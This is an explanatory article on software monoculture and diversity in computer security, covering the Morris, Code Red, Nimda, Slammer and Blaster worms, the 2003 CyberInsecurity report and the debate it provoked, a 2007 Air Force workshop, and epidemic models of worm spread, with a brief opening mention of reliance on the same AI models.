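# Software monoculture and diversity as a defense in computer security, and what they teach about relying on the same AI everywhere

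## What is a software monoculture, and why might it be dangerous?

A software monoculture is a population of computers most of which run the same software and so share its flaws. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop, often a single variety, over a wide area. Software monocultures form because one product costs less to make and support than several, people need to exchange files, and staff who know one system can work on any machine that runs it. They are dangerous because an attack that works on one machine will probably work on the others too. Seven security experts criticized Microsoft's dominance for this reason in 2003. As a defense, researchers have studied running different products side by side and automatically varying the copies of one program. The same worry now applies to AI, where many organizations may come to rely on the same few models.

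### How an outsider takes over a program

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change, usually from the software's maker, that removes the flaw. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. A worm outbreak is a cascade failure, in which each compromised machine helps compromise others.

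Many serious vulnerabilities involve corrupting a program's memory. The Morris worm of 1988 exploited one, which Spafford (1991) traced step by step in *The Internet Worm Incident*. Unix computers of the time ran a small background program that answered requests about who was logged in. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for a request but never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess spilled into neighboring memory and overwrote the return address, the stored location where the processor resumes work when a routine ends. The new address pointed back into the request, where the worm's author had placed a few machine instructions. When the routine ended, the processor ran them, which gave the worm a command line on the machine.

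For this to work, the author had to know where the request would sit in memory and which instructions the processor could run. Those details were the same on every VAX computer running the standard Berkeley version of Unix, so one string of bytes worked on all of them. On Sun workstations the same string only crashed the program. This difference gave little protection, since Spafford estimated that a few hours' work would have produced a version for Suns. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes a similar case from 2001, when a worm called Code Red II took over web servers on Windows 2000 but only crashed those on Windows NT. Randomization, a later technique, deliberately creates such mismatches between an attack and its target.

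Some exploits don't depend on the layout of memory. The Morris worm also got in through sendmail, the standard mail program, whose debugging option let a stranger put commands where a recipient's address belonged.

### Spare copies and shared flaws

Redundancy means having spare copies of a component, whether or not the copies differ. It works very well against random failure. Suppose a server has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking down in a given month because some part wears out, and that breakdowns are independent. The chance that two servers both break down that month is then 1 in 10,000. In general, if each server has a chance *p* of breaking down, the chance that all *n* servers do is *pⁿ*.

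In a common-mode failure, several components fail at once from a shared cause, and identical copies do not protect against it. Suppose each of *n* servers has an independent chance *p* of failing, and let *q* be the chance that someone finds and exploits a flaw they all share. The attacker can send the same input to all of them, so the chance of losing every server is *q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*. If *p* is 1 in 100 and *q* is 1 in 1,000, a single server has about an 11 in 1,000 chance of failing. A second server cuts the chance of losing everything to 1.1 in 1,000. More copies barely reduce the chance further, because it cannot fall below *q*.

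Door locks illustrate the difference between redundancy and diversity. A second lock of the same model provides redundancy. It helps if the first one breaks, but anyone who can pick the first can pick the second. A lock from another maker adds natural diversity, the kind that exists between products from different people, such as Windows and Linux. Artificial diversity comes from a tool that automatically varies copies of one program without changing its normal behavior. Similarly, a locksmith can cut each lock in an apartment block to a different key. The locks all turn the same way and one tenant's key will not open the next tenant's door, but they all share any defect in the design.

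Whether variety helps also depends on how much of a system an attacker has to break. In a weakest-link system, compromising any one component is enough to cause the harm. A house with two outside doors is an example, and fitting a different make of lock to each door may only let a burglar choose the easier one. In an all-must-fail system, the harm occurs only if every component is compromised. A safe-deposit box that needs both the customer's key and the bank's key works this way, so a thief facing two different kinds of lock has to defeat each separately. Computer networks can be either type. If every machine in an office holds the same confidential file, a thief needs to break into only one of them. If a hospital can keep admitting patients as long as one machine still works, an attacker has to bring down all of them to stop admissions.

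### The worms of 1988 to 2003

Robert T. Morris, a student at Cornell, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. Within about six hours it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines that ran variants of Berkeley Unix. Logs at the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 attempts in twelve hours, all against machines the worm couldn't infect. Spafford estimated that it infected less than 5% of a network of some 60,000 computers, or under 3,000, while *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, put the number at up to 6,000. No patches for the flaws were in circulation beforehand. Programmers at Berkeley posted a partial patch within twelve hours, but it fixed only sendmail, and the worm reinfected patched machines at Purdue by another route.

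Spafford wrote that promoting "a diversity of incompatible software options" would be the wrong reaction to the worm, because the common system had helped to defeat it as well as to spread it. People across the country could study the same source code and pass each other fixes, and splitting them among incompatible systems would shrink the pool of expertise. His argument applies to patches generally, because a uniform population needs only one patch for a given flaw. The later worms showed that this helps only if owners install the patch.

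The Code Red worm attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the worm appeared on 12 July. Its first version did little because every copy tried the same list of addresses. On 19 July a corrected version began choosing addresses at random. Moore, Shannon and Brown were already recording unsolicited traffic to a large research network, so they could identify infected computers by their probes to nonexistent machines. *Code-Red* (2002) reports more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new ones a minute. So many machines were attacking by then that some computers were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

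Staniford and colleagues found that a standard equation for epidemics fitted Code Red's rise reasonably well:

*da/dt = K a (1 − a)*

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and *K* is the number of victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start, when nearly all the others are still uninfected. Growth is exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of uninfected machines. *K* rises with the number of machines that run the vulnerable software, because a random probe is more likely to hit one. A worm that attacks popular software therefore spreads faster and infects more machines. On 19 July *K* was about 1.8. When the same worm revived on 1 August it was about 0.7, from which Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to less than 40% of its July level. That estimate looks too low, because Moore and colleagues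 counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of 1 August, roughly three quarters of the July total.

Nimda followed on 18 September 2001. CERT/CC (2001), the response center at Carnegie Mellon University that grew out of the Morris episode, listed every version of Windows from 95 to 2000 as vulnerable. The worm spread in at least five ways, including by email, through infected web pages and through back doors left by Code Red II. A patch had been public since the previous month. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour. The total number of infected machines is uncertain. Staniford and colleagues reported 63,000 attacking machines at that laboratory alone, probably an undercount because it included only attacks over the web. *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), GAO testimony to Congress, cited reports of hundreds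 of thousands worldwide.

Slammer, which struck on 25 January 2003, spread far faster. It attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server and its smaller version, MSDE 2000, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. The worm fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply from the victim, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted at least 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Network operators began to filter its traffic within the hour, too late to protect most of the vulnerable machines.

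The worm's speed follows from simple arithmetic. The Internet's addressing scheme had room for about 4.3 billion addresses, so the 75,000 vulnerable machines occupied roughly one address in 57,000. Early in the outbreak, each copy of the worm tried about 4,000 addresses a second, so it found a victim about every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double about every ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), by the same team, gives the doubling time as 8.5 seconds.

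The Slammer worm counts against the simplest argument for avoiding monoculture, which is that rare programs are safe. The 75,000 machines it infected were a tiny part of the Internet. If half of them had run some other database, the number infected would have doubled about every twenty seconds instead of every ten. There would have been half as many victims, but still no time for anyone to react. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, and concluded that less popular software had become a viable target. Slammer also affected people who ran other software. Its traffic cut off whole sites, and the disruption extended to canceled flights, cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington.

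On 11 August 2003, the Blaster worm attacked Windows itself, through a service that lets one computer run a procedure on another. Microsoft had announced the flaw and issued a patch on 16 July, and within nine days outsiders had published code that exploited it. According to Dacey, the worm reportedly infected more than 120,000 unpatched computers in its first 36 hours, and the Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration had to shut down. Many federal agencies, under orders since late July to report on their patching, had finished it and saw few Blaster infections. GAO saw the remedy mainly as prompt patching and, in the longer run, better-written software. The record partly supports this view, since patches existed before four of the five worms. But many owners failed to install them each time, and patching can't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

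### The comparison with crops

Farmers who plant one variety over a whole district run a similar risk. A disease that can infect one plant can infect its neighbors, and it travels faster when the susceptible plants stand closer together. The comparison is fairly exact in this respect, since the equation that fitted the spread of Code Red also describes an epidemic in a limited population whose members are all equally likely to infect one another.

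The analogy with crop disease fails because attackers, unlike a blight, choose their targets. Staniford and colleagues expected worm writers to give "considerable scrutiny" to services that were both uniform and widespread, because a flaw there would let a worm infect the most machines and spread fastest. Popular software thus faces a danger that a popular variety of wheat does not, because its popularity gives attackers a reason to look for flaws. In the formula for spare copies, *q* would rise with the number of machines at stake.

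Variety also protects computers less dependably than it protects crops, because attackers can choose to adapt. A fungus that cannot infect the next variety needs a chance mutation to do so, whereas a programmer can write a second exploit. Morris gave his worm separate versions for VAX and Sun machines, and Nimda could infect computers in several ways. The protection a second system adds therefore depends partly on how hard it is to break and whether the machines running it are worth the effort to an attacker.

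## What did the 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance argue, and how did critics answer?

On 24 September 2003, six weeks after the Blaster worm, seven security specialists published a report blaming much of the Internet's insecurity on Microsoft's dominance. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that nearly every personal computer ran Microsoft's operating system, so one attack could reach most of them, and that governments should step in. Dan Geer, the lead author, had a doctorate in biostatistics and was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy.

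Others had made the argument and used the word "monoculture" before 2003. Geer later said that credit for the word probably belonged to Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, for a 1997 workshop paper. Strassmann (1998), in *Microsoft: A U.S. Security Threat*, warned that terrorists and criminals would exploit flaws in systems that were on their way to running most of the country's information infrastructure. In early 2002 two biologists wrote in a letter to *Emerging Infectious Diseases* that an "electronic monoculture" improved communication but raised the risk of contagion (quoted in Mike Gunderloy, *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, ADTmag).

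### Cascades, complexity and lock-in

Geer and colleagues held that an attack on computers could threaten a whole society in only two ways. It could hit a unique, indispensable target, such as the computer that handles emergency calls or the one that controls an airport's flights, or it could cascade, as Nimda and Slammer had. A country can identify its unique targets in advance and concentrate money and skilled staff on them, and they thought that advanced countries had largely done so. Nobody can do the same for millions of home and office machines, whose owners are not security experts and should not need to be. The number of networked computers was growing by about 50% a year, mostly among such owners, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every eighteen months. If a constant share of machines was open to misuse, they estimated, the power available to attackers doubled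 every ten months.

According to the report, spare copies protect cheaply against random faults but not against cascades, in which a failure spreads from machine to machine through a flaw they all share. To limit cascades, the report recommended using more than one kind of computer and more than one operating system, so that any single attack would stop before reaching every machine. The market offered little of that variety. The research firm IDC estimated that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another firm, OneStat.com, put Windows' market share above 97%.

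The report also claimed that Windows was unusually complex and therefore had unusually many flaws. This claim is separate from the one about popularity, since even a well-written system on 97% of desks would be a monoculture. The report estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones. Assuming that complexity rises with the square of code length, it concluded that one should expect 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That figure comes from a rule of thumb, not a count of flaws, and is the least secure step in the report. The evidence on patching was better. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by mid-September, about one every six days. Ordinary users did not understand them, and operators of critical systems dared not install them without long testing, so unpatched flaws piled up in both groups.

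"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" also argued that lock-in kept customers from diversifying on their own. According to the report, Microsoft tied its applications closely to Windows through undocumented interfaces that it could change at will, so competitors could not easily write replacements. People who needed to exchange files with Microsoft Office users had to use Office too, and that usually meant using Windows.

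The report based its remedies on the lock-in claim. It argued that splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would do little good, because the split would create two monopolies. It recommended that governments make Microsoft publish its interfaces, and either release Office for Linux and the Macintosh or document its protocols well enough for others to build alternatives. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in a government, a rule it said "would moot monoculture risk." That claim was too strong, because under such a cap a single worm could still take half the machines in the electricity industry. Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005) cited work by Sean Gorman of George Mason University that found a sharp turn for the worse once one platform reached 43% of communicating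 machines, which is below the proposed cap.

### The publisher, the dismissal and the grant

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members included Microsoft's rivals Sun and Oracle, published the report and added an introduction accusing Microsoft of complicating its software to shut out competitors illegally. Geer told reporters that the seven had written the report on their own initiative and without funding, according to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003). A lobby group that Microsoft had helped to found called the report a shameless campaign to enrich a few companies. In Redmond Magazine's *Does Windows Endanger Society?* (2003), the Windows security writer Roberta Bragg advised the authors to find a more independent forum. Who published the argument has no bearing on whether it is right, but readers had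 reason to examine the remedies closely, because open interfaces would have helped Microsoft's competitors whether or not they made anyone safer.

Microsoft was also a client of @stake. On the Wednesday the report appeared, Geer told reporters that he worked for @stake but that the opinions were his own. On Thursday the company announced that he had left and that his last day had been Tuesday. An unnamed @stake official told Computerworld that the reason was respect for clients, not the report's content. @stake said it had not known of the paper before publication, and both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part. Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, reported that Schneier, one of the seven authors and a member of @stake's advisory board, spoke of "a lot of pressure" that might not have been overt. Geer thought the truth would never come out, because a powerful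 customer does not need to ask. Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, adds that Geer had asked nine academics to sign the paper and all nine declined. Geer said they had found it "too hot," though Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers he had consulted, gave other reasons.

By Geer's account, members of Congress were questioning the Department of Homeland Security's chief information officer about monoculture ten days after the report was published, but the department still went on to equip itself with more than 200,000 Microsoft desktops. In October 2003, the consultancy Gartner advised companies to run other platforms in certain areas, according to RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003).

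In November the National Science Foundation granted $750,000 to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of New Mexico to study software monocultures. Geer presents the grant as a result of the report, but the universities had applied almost a year earlier, according to OODA Loop's *U.S. funds study of tech monocultures*, so the report cannot have prompted the application. Forrest and her colleagues also planned a different remedy from the report's. They meant to vary copies of the same software automatically, because paying separate teams to write separate versions was slow and expensive. Dawn Song of Carnegie Mellon explained in Newswise's *Taking Cues from Mother Nature to Foil Cyber Attacks* that this might not make any one computer harder to attack, but should make the whole population of computers more resilient.

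### What variety costs, and who pays

In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a pair of opposed essays, Microsoft's Dave Aucsmith first answered that companies standardize to save money. He wrote that several systems cost more to buy, run and maintain than one, and that companies would have to develop their custom programs separately for each. An airline, he pointed out, does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them.

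Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief trustworthy computing strategist, cited Southwest Airlines when he debated Geer at the USENIX computing conference in Boston on 30 June 2004. Southwest flew only the Boeing 737, so any of its pilots and mechanics could work on any of its planes. An order grounding the 737 would ground its whole fleet, but Southwest accepted that risk to save money (IT World Canada, 2004).

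Geer agreed that diversity was expensive but replied that the wrong people bore the cost of uniformity. Some companies will always fail to patch, and their infected machines can disrupt everybody else. "I don't care what you get," he told the audience. "I just don't want it." The airline comparison is weak here. Southwest would bear most of the loss from a grounding, so it has good reason to weigh the risk properly. A company with infected computers passes part of the loss to strangers, as Slammer's victims did, and will leave that part out of its own cost-benefit analysis. In his essay opposite Aucsmith's, Geer added that uniformity also has running costs. A farm monoculture needs more and more fertilizer and pesticide, and he saw system administrators' labor as the equivalent in computing.

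Most versions of the cost objection concern variety inside one organization. Gunderloy doubted that a company's staff could secure eight kinds of web server and five databases as well as one of each. Bragg recalled that Windows NT had come with extra components for running OS/2 and POSIX programs, and that the first security advice was to remove them. But the 50% cap applied to a whole industry or government, so an industry could meet it even if every firm ran a single system, as long as enough firms chose different ones. Such firms would avoid most of the extra staffing but would still have trouble exchanging files, which the open interfaces were meant to make easier.

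### Whether Windows machines were alike

Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, denied that there was a monoculture. He wrote that his own machine's security depended on a mix of default settings, patch levels, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus signatures. Windows would become a monoculture only if every machine had the same ones, which he said would never happen. Ranum (2005), in the mailing-list post *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, called the concept of software monoculture "ridiculous" for the time being. Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, similarly questioned what counts as "essentially the same software."

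Geer (2004) quoted Ranum at length in his speech for the USENIX debate, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, and replied that Ranum had mistaken monoculture for cloning. He argued that a monoculture is a threat even if its machines are not identical, as long as the number sharing a vulnerability passes some critical threshold, which people may notice only after they have crossed it. He added that worms make their victims more alike. If a worm can get in through any of ten flaws and leaves a back door behind, machines that began with different flaws end up with the same back door.

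Geer and Ranum disagreed about what share of machines one exploit can take over. The worms of 2001 to 2003 give Ranum some support, since each infected only a small part of the world's Windows computers. But much of the variety that limited them came from differences in patching, which don't help against an unknown flaw. Geer observed that every global outbreak up to then had used a publicly known flaw, but he suspected that whoever wrote the Witty worm had known of the flaw it used before it was announced. Witty appeared less than 48 hours after the announcement and started from over a hundred machines at once. Firewalls and unusual settings could still stop this kind of attack, so Ranum's point partly holds.

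Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, objected that every computer on the Internet shares the flaws of TCP/IP, the basic rules for moving data, and that nobody had removed those rules. Geer answered that a protocol is only a specification, and that the danger arises when everyone uses the same program to carry it out. He cited recent attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Its messages use a notation called ASN.1, which is so complicated that nearly the whole world relied on one compiler for it, and therefore on the same code. The distinction matters for the remedies because different systems can replace one another only if they follow common rules.

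### How many systems would be enough

Charney's best argument at USENIX was the Slammer worm, which had slowed the Internet despite infecting only a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on it. If so few machines could slow it, he said, "we'd have to diversify operating systems not into two but into millions," eWeek reported.

He was largely right about the harm done by a worm's traffic, which depends on the absolute number of infected machines. If Slammer's 75,000 victims had been spread evenly over *n* incompatible database programs, a worm written for one of them could have infected 75,000/*n* machines, and reducing that to 1,000 would have taken 75 programs. But limiting harm to the infected machines themselves doesn't take millions of different systems, because if a worm erases every disk it reaches, a second system with half the market cuts the loss in half.

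Charney also attacked "forced diversity" and wanted the market to decide which products won. A cap on Windows' market share would override customers' judgment if they had chosen Windows freely. But Geer and colleagues maintained that customers were locked in because leaving was too hard, which would make market share poor evidence of what they preferred. About two thirds of the audience favored more variety both before the debate and in a show of hands afterward, though eWeek's reporter thought many had agreed with Charney more than they expected to.

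### Whether attackers follow market share

Several critics thought a rival to Windows would become the next target. The analyst Michael Gartenberg said in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that Macintosh users had regularly suffered from viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. In *Just how is this news?*, Bradner (2004) granted that an organization with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about 10% of its machines to a new flaw. But he doubted anyone could find more than three for personal computers, and he called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant" because companies were not going to switch.

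Gunderloy disputed the premise. Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's web server, and the mail program sendmail and the address-lookup program BIND were more common on the Internet than anything from Microsoft, yet he had seen no comparable worms against them. He attributed the worms against Microsoft's software to careless programming and to the number of people who disliked the company. The Morris worm had used sendmail to spread in 1988, but his examples still suggest that popularity is only one of the things that attract attackers.

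The market-share view is less of an objection to the report than its supporters supposed. If attackers concentrate on whatever most people use, then dominance is dangerous, as the report claimed. Peter Gutmann, another of the seven authors, told the NZ Herald that the same problem would arise if everyone used Linux. The view does undermine the advice to switch to a rare system for safety, since the protection shrinks as more people switch.

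If users were split evenly between two systems, attackers would need two exploits to reach everyone. Cowan (2003), in *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, thought this was not worthwhile, because an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort, and the defender also spends about twice the effort deploying them, so neither side gains. His reasoning holds for a single organization that runs both systems, but not for a population in which each organization runs one, where the attacker's work doubles but each defender's stays roughly the same.

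### Geer's calculation of 2005

Two years after the report, Geer tried to put a number on the danger to a single company. Let *x* be the chance that any one machine catches an infection from outside during some period, and *y* the number of machines. If infections are independent, the chance that every machine escapes is (1 − *x*)ʸ, and the chance that at least one does not is

*1 − (1 − x)ʸ*

Geer then asked how small *x* must be to keep that chance to one half. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 gives *x* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*y*), or roughly 0.69 divided by *y*. That is about 1 in 7,200 for 5,000 machines and about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 machines. Geer applied this to the web. If each employee visited one site at random, about 3,400 infected sites out of some 25 million would give a company of 5,000 an even chance of trouble, and about 175 would do the same for a company of 100,000.

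The formula gives only the chance that an infection gets in. Geer assumed that it would then spread to every machine, so the whole company would be lost. The monoculture argument depends entirely on that assumption, because the formula is the same for a company with mixed systems. To extend his example, suppose that the 5,000 machines together have a 50% chance of letting an infection in, and that half of them run a second system that the first one's infections cannot reach. Each half then has a 29% chance of being lost. The chance of losing everything drops from 50% to about 9%, and the average loss drops from 50% of the machines to 29%, but the chance of losing something is still 50%.

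Readers of *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (Schneier, 2005), a blog post that linked to the article, found two more weaknesses. One noted that infections among similar machines come in clusters and are not independent, so the chance of at least one infection is lower than the formula gives for the same *x*. Another suggested keeping one operating system and putting firewalls between ten groups of machines. By Geer's own formula, that works better than adding a second system. Each group of 500 would have about a 7% chance of being infected, so the average loss would be about 7%, provided that the firewalls held.

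The same article contained an arithmetic error. Geer started from a report that attackers were adding 30,000 computers a day to botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and assumed that each stayed hijacked for 100 days. Out of 200 million PCs worldwide, he estimated that 15% were compromised. But 30,000 a day for 100 days is 3 million machines, or 1.5%. He had written 30,000 as 30 × 10⁴, which is ten times too many. A reader of the blog caught the error in December 2005, but an eWeek column repeated the 15% figure the following year. The corrected figure is not a good estimate of all infected PCs either, because it covers only botnets and the 100 days were a guess. The eWeek column also remarked that the massive cascades predicted in the 2003 report had not happened.

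### Schneier's change of mind

In 2010 Schneier and Ranum returned to the dispute in a pair of essays. In *Software Monoculture*, Schneier restated the argument he had signed in 2003. He said it made sense up to a point, then raised three objections.

He now accepted much of Ranum's point that computers with the same operating system still differ from one another. They sit behind different firewalls, run different antivirus programs, and have different patches and settings. Because of this, the Storm worm reached only between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Ten million machines is still a lot, though, and infecting a small fraction of machines can do wide damage, by Charney's reasoning about Slammer.

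He agreed with Aucsmith about cost, but thought that running half Windows and half Linux would not double a company's expenses, since some skills carry over. Even so, he argued, one system locked down by experts is far safer than two configured by less expert staff. Several readers replied that he was considering a single company, while the argument concerned the whole country. One wrote that if half of a country's companies ran another system, half the country would still be working after an attack.

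Finally, he objected that two or three products provide very little diversity. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, and by that standard "two is little better than one." He argued that a mixed network might even be less secure, because its security is mainly that of its weakest component and each added system gives attackers another way in. This is true of a weakest-link system but not of an all-must-fail system. The split company above cut its chance of total loss from 50% to 9% by adding only one system.

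In Securosis's summary of the exchange, Ranum argued that attackers had been breaking into systems every week for fifteen years and the Internet had carried on. A Securosis reader suggested that this was because most intruders wanted to use the machines they captured rather than disable them, and that the danger might return in a war where the aim was destruction.

Schneier did not withdraw the claim that monoculture is dangerous, but he thought looking after the systems already in place mattered more than adding different ones. A lobster lays thousands of eggs and ignores them, while a bird lays a few and guards them, and he thought computer infrastructure was more like the bird's nest.

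## When does mixing platforms make a network safer, and when does it not?

Schneier's warning that a mixed network may be only as secure as its weakest part is right for some networks and wrong for others. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a working exploit for each platform in a given period, independently of the others, and uses every exploit they get. An organization with one platform has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. If it divides them equally among four platforms, it still loses 10% of them on average, because each quarter has the same 10% risk. But its chance of losing all four quarters falls to 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, while its chance of losing at least one rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

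Those figures assume that a captured machine can't endanger machines on other platforms. In many offices it can, because the machines accept one another's logins and files. If one compromise is enough to reach everything, the chance of losing everything is 34%, and the organization would be safer with one platform.

| | One platform | Four platforms, no spread between them | Four platforms, one compromise reaches all |
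|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of machines lost | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Chance of losing something | 10% | 34% | 34% |
| Chance of losing half or more | 10% | 5% | 34% |
| Chance of losing everything | 10% | 0.01% | 34% |

Using four separate platforms therefore makes a system much safer if it fails only when all four fail, but less safe if it fails when any one does, even if nothing spreads. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a best case, because different products sometimes share a flaw.

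### The Air Force workshop of 2007

By 2007 the US Air Force had begun to require that new desktop computers run virtually identical versions of one operating system and one set of applications, which worried security experts. On 30 October that year, at the request of the office of the Air Force's chief information officer, eighteen speakers met in Virginia to discuss the risks. They included Stephanie Forrest and specialists from Microsoft, Google and the National Security Agency (NSA). Fred Schneider (2008) set out the findings in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. He had written them up with Ken Birman, his colleague at Cornell University.

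Birman and Schneider sorted attacks by who had introduced the weakness. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by the person who set up or uses the machine, such as a password left at its default. A technology attack exploits an error by the software's designers or programmers, as Slammer did. A trust attack exploits a decision by the network's designer about which machines may rely on which others. The intruder captures one machine and uses its privileges to get into the rest.

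A single platform helps against configuration attacks because experts can carefully lock down one setup. If every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly have set one up badly. But a single platform makes technology attacks more dangerous, because one exploit works everywhere. Mixed platforms make trust attacks easier within an enclave, a group of machines that trust each other more than they trust outsiders. An intruder can break into whichever machine has a flaw they can exploit, then move on to the others, as the last column of the table shows.

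The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with the single platform, because the participants believed that configuration errors were the most common weakness and the easiest to exploit. To defend the platform against technology attacks, the workshop recommended artificial diversity. It said the Air Force should move quickly from Windows XP to Windows Vista, which placed parts of the operating system at random memory locations, and should press application makers to do something similar. The thousands of machines would then look identical to administrators, but the memory addresses that some exploits depended on would differ from machine to machine. The workshop also recommended redesigning the enclaves so that machines granted each other fewer privileges, as a defense against trust attacks.

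This advice depended on a guess about how attackers were getting in. The participants received no data on how common configuration attacks were, though they supposed that the NSA had some. Artificial diversity also had known limits. It stops an attack only with some probability, usually by turning a takeover into a crash. That works well for a machine full of secrets but poorly for a system that has to keep running in combat.

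Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defended combining a monoculture with automated diversity by considering how attackers would react. The workshop report had already sketched this reasoning. A hostile state has little reason to use a subtle exploit when a careless setting will let it in, so today's attacks are a poor guide to tomorrow's. Once uniform settings close that route, attackers turn to programming flaws, which are the same on every machine in a monoculture. If randomization blocks those, they turn to misplaced trust. On this argument, standardization and randomization belong together, because an organization that standardizes first and puts off the randomization draws attackers toward the kind of attack it is least able to withstand. Birman and Schneider warned the Air Force that it would run a serious risk if it did so.

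The workshop also found that a successful standard is a monoculture. Its example, web-based email, is evidence against Geer's view that the danger lies in shared programs and not in protocols. Web-based email relied on browsers that run scripts downloaded from elsewhere, so any browser that follows the standard may run a hostile script, whoever wrote the browser. A second implementation does not protect against an attack that uses the standard as designed. Open standards also don't guarantee that a second implementation will exist. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) says they should in theory produce many, but describes a widespread software monoculture on today's Internet.

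The workshop found no principled way to compare a uniform system with a diverse one, because nobody had a sound measure of diversity. Counting products is not enough, since different products may share much of their code and copies of the same product may run in very different settings. Buyers can also add a monoculture without noticing. For example, the Air Force was considering running many servers on a few physical machines, under a program called a virtual machine manager. Anyone who broke into that program would control all the servers it hosted, even if each ran a different operating system.

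Uniform machines can also help defend one another, as Spafford had observed of the programmers who fought the Morris worm. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed automating this in *Application Communities*. Many copies of one program would share the work of watching for attacks, and a copy that detected one would warn the others. A warning helps only the copies it reaches before the attack does, and the Slammer worm left about ten minutes for warnings to arrive.

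### Whether an infection keeps spreading

In the four-platform example, all the machines on one platform are compromised together. But an infection that spreads from neighbor to neighbor may die out before it reaches them all, and mixing platforms can then reduce the average loss as well as the chance of total loss.

Suppose an infected machine infects each vulnerable neighbor at a rate *β* and its owner cleans it at a rate *δ*. If every machine has about *k* vulnerable neighbors, then early in an outbreak each infected machine infects roughly *βk/δ* others before it is cleaned. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1 and can persist if it is above 1, so the epidemic threshold is *β/δ = 1/k*. If the machines are instead split at random among *n* equally common platforms, an exploit for one platform works on only about *k/n* of a machine's neighbors, and the threshold rises to *n/k*.

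With 20 neighbors per machine, for example, the threshold is 0.05 on a single platform and 0.2 on four. An infection with *β/δ* = 0.1 would spread through the single-platform network, where each infected machine infects an average of two others, but die out in the four-platform network, where the average is 0.5 machines.

O'Donnell and Sethu (2005), in *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation*, found the same effect on a map of routes between networks using IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing scheme, and on a randomly generated graph. Even assigning software at random raised the threshold, and planning the assignment raised it further. Their planning method came from graph coloring, a branch of mathematics in which each point on a diagram gets a color and linked points should get different ones. Here the colors are software packages, and usually only a few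 packages do the same job, so some linked points will have to share one. One measure of success is how few links join points with the same package.

Central planning is unrealistic when machines belong to many different owners. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, therefore devised ways to assign software without a central planner and simulated them on a network reconstructed from email logs at Drexel University. An attacker may interfere with the assignment itself, for instance by making a captured machine misreport what it runs. Combinations of assignment strategies withstood attack better than any single strategy.

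These results weaken on networks in which a few machines have very many connections, which physicists call scale-free. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, found that such a network has no epidemic threshold, so even a slowly spreading infection can survive. Dividing the machines among four platforms would not restore the threshold, because the best-connected machines would still have many vulnerable neighbors. The division could still reduce the damage considerably. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* adds that when an infection spreads slowly, the share of machines infected at any time is exponentially small.

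The arrangement of neighbors also matters only if the infection can spread only along existing links, as an email virus does. Slammer tried addresses at random, so every machine on the Internet was in effect a neighbor of every other. Arranging platforms so that neighbors differed would have achieved nothing against it, and owners could not clean machines nearly fast enough for the threshold to matter.

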